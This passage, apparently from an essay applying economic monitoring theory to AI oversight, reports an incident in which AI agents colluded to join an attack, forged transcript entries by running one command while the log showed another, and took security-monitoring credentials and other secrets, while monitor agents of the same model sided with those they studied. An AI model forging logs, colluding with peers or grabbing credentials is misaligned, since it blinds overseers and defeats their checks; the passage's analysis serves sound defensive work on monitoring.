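**Collusion.** In Tirole's model, the board can prevent collusion by paying the monitor more for a report than the engineer can offer for silence. An AI monitor may collude without a bribe. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of their analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were studying. The investigators didn't catch them lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

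The agents in the attack also recruited one another easily. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it. If a monitor is as willing to help its peers as these agents were, no reward r will change that. A developer can use a monitor based on a different model, preferably from another company, and have people read some of the raw transcripts. A different model may still share some weaknesses, since companies train their models in similar ways.

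Baliga's distinction assumed that nobody could forge hard information, and a server log seemed nearly impossible to forge. But the agents at OpenAI developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%, though all were small and obvious experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may refer to different logs, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues explain the difference.

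The agents also obtained credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool, along with hundreds of other stored secrets. In the monitoring models, engineers can skip a test or offer a favour, but they can't interfere with the equipment that monitors them. If AI agents might be able to do so, a developer needs to check the transcript against a second record, such as a log of network traffic, kept on a system the agents can't reach. Without that record, the transcript is soft evidence, because the agent under investigation may have helped to write it.
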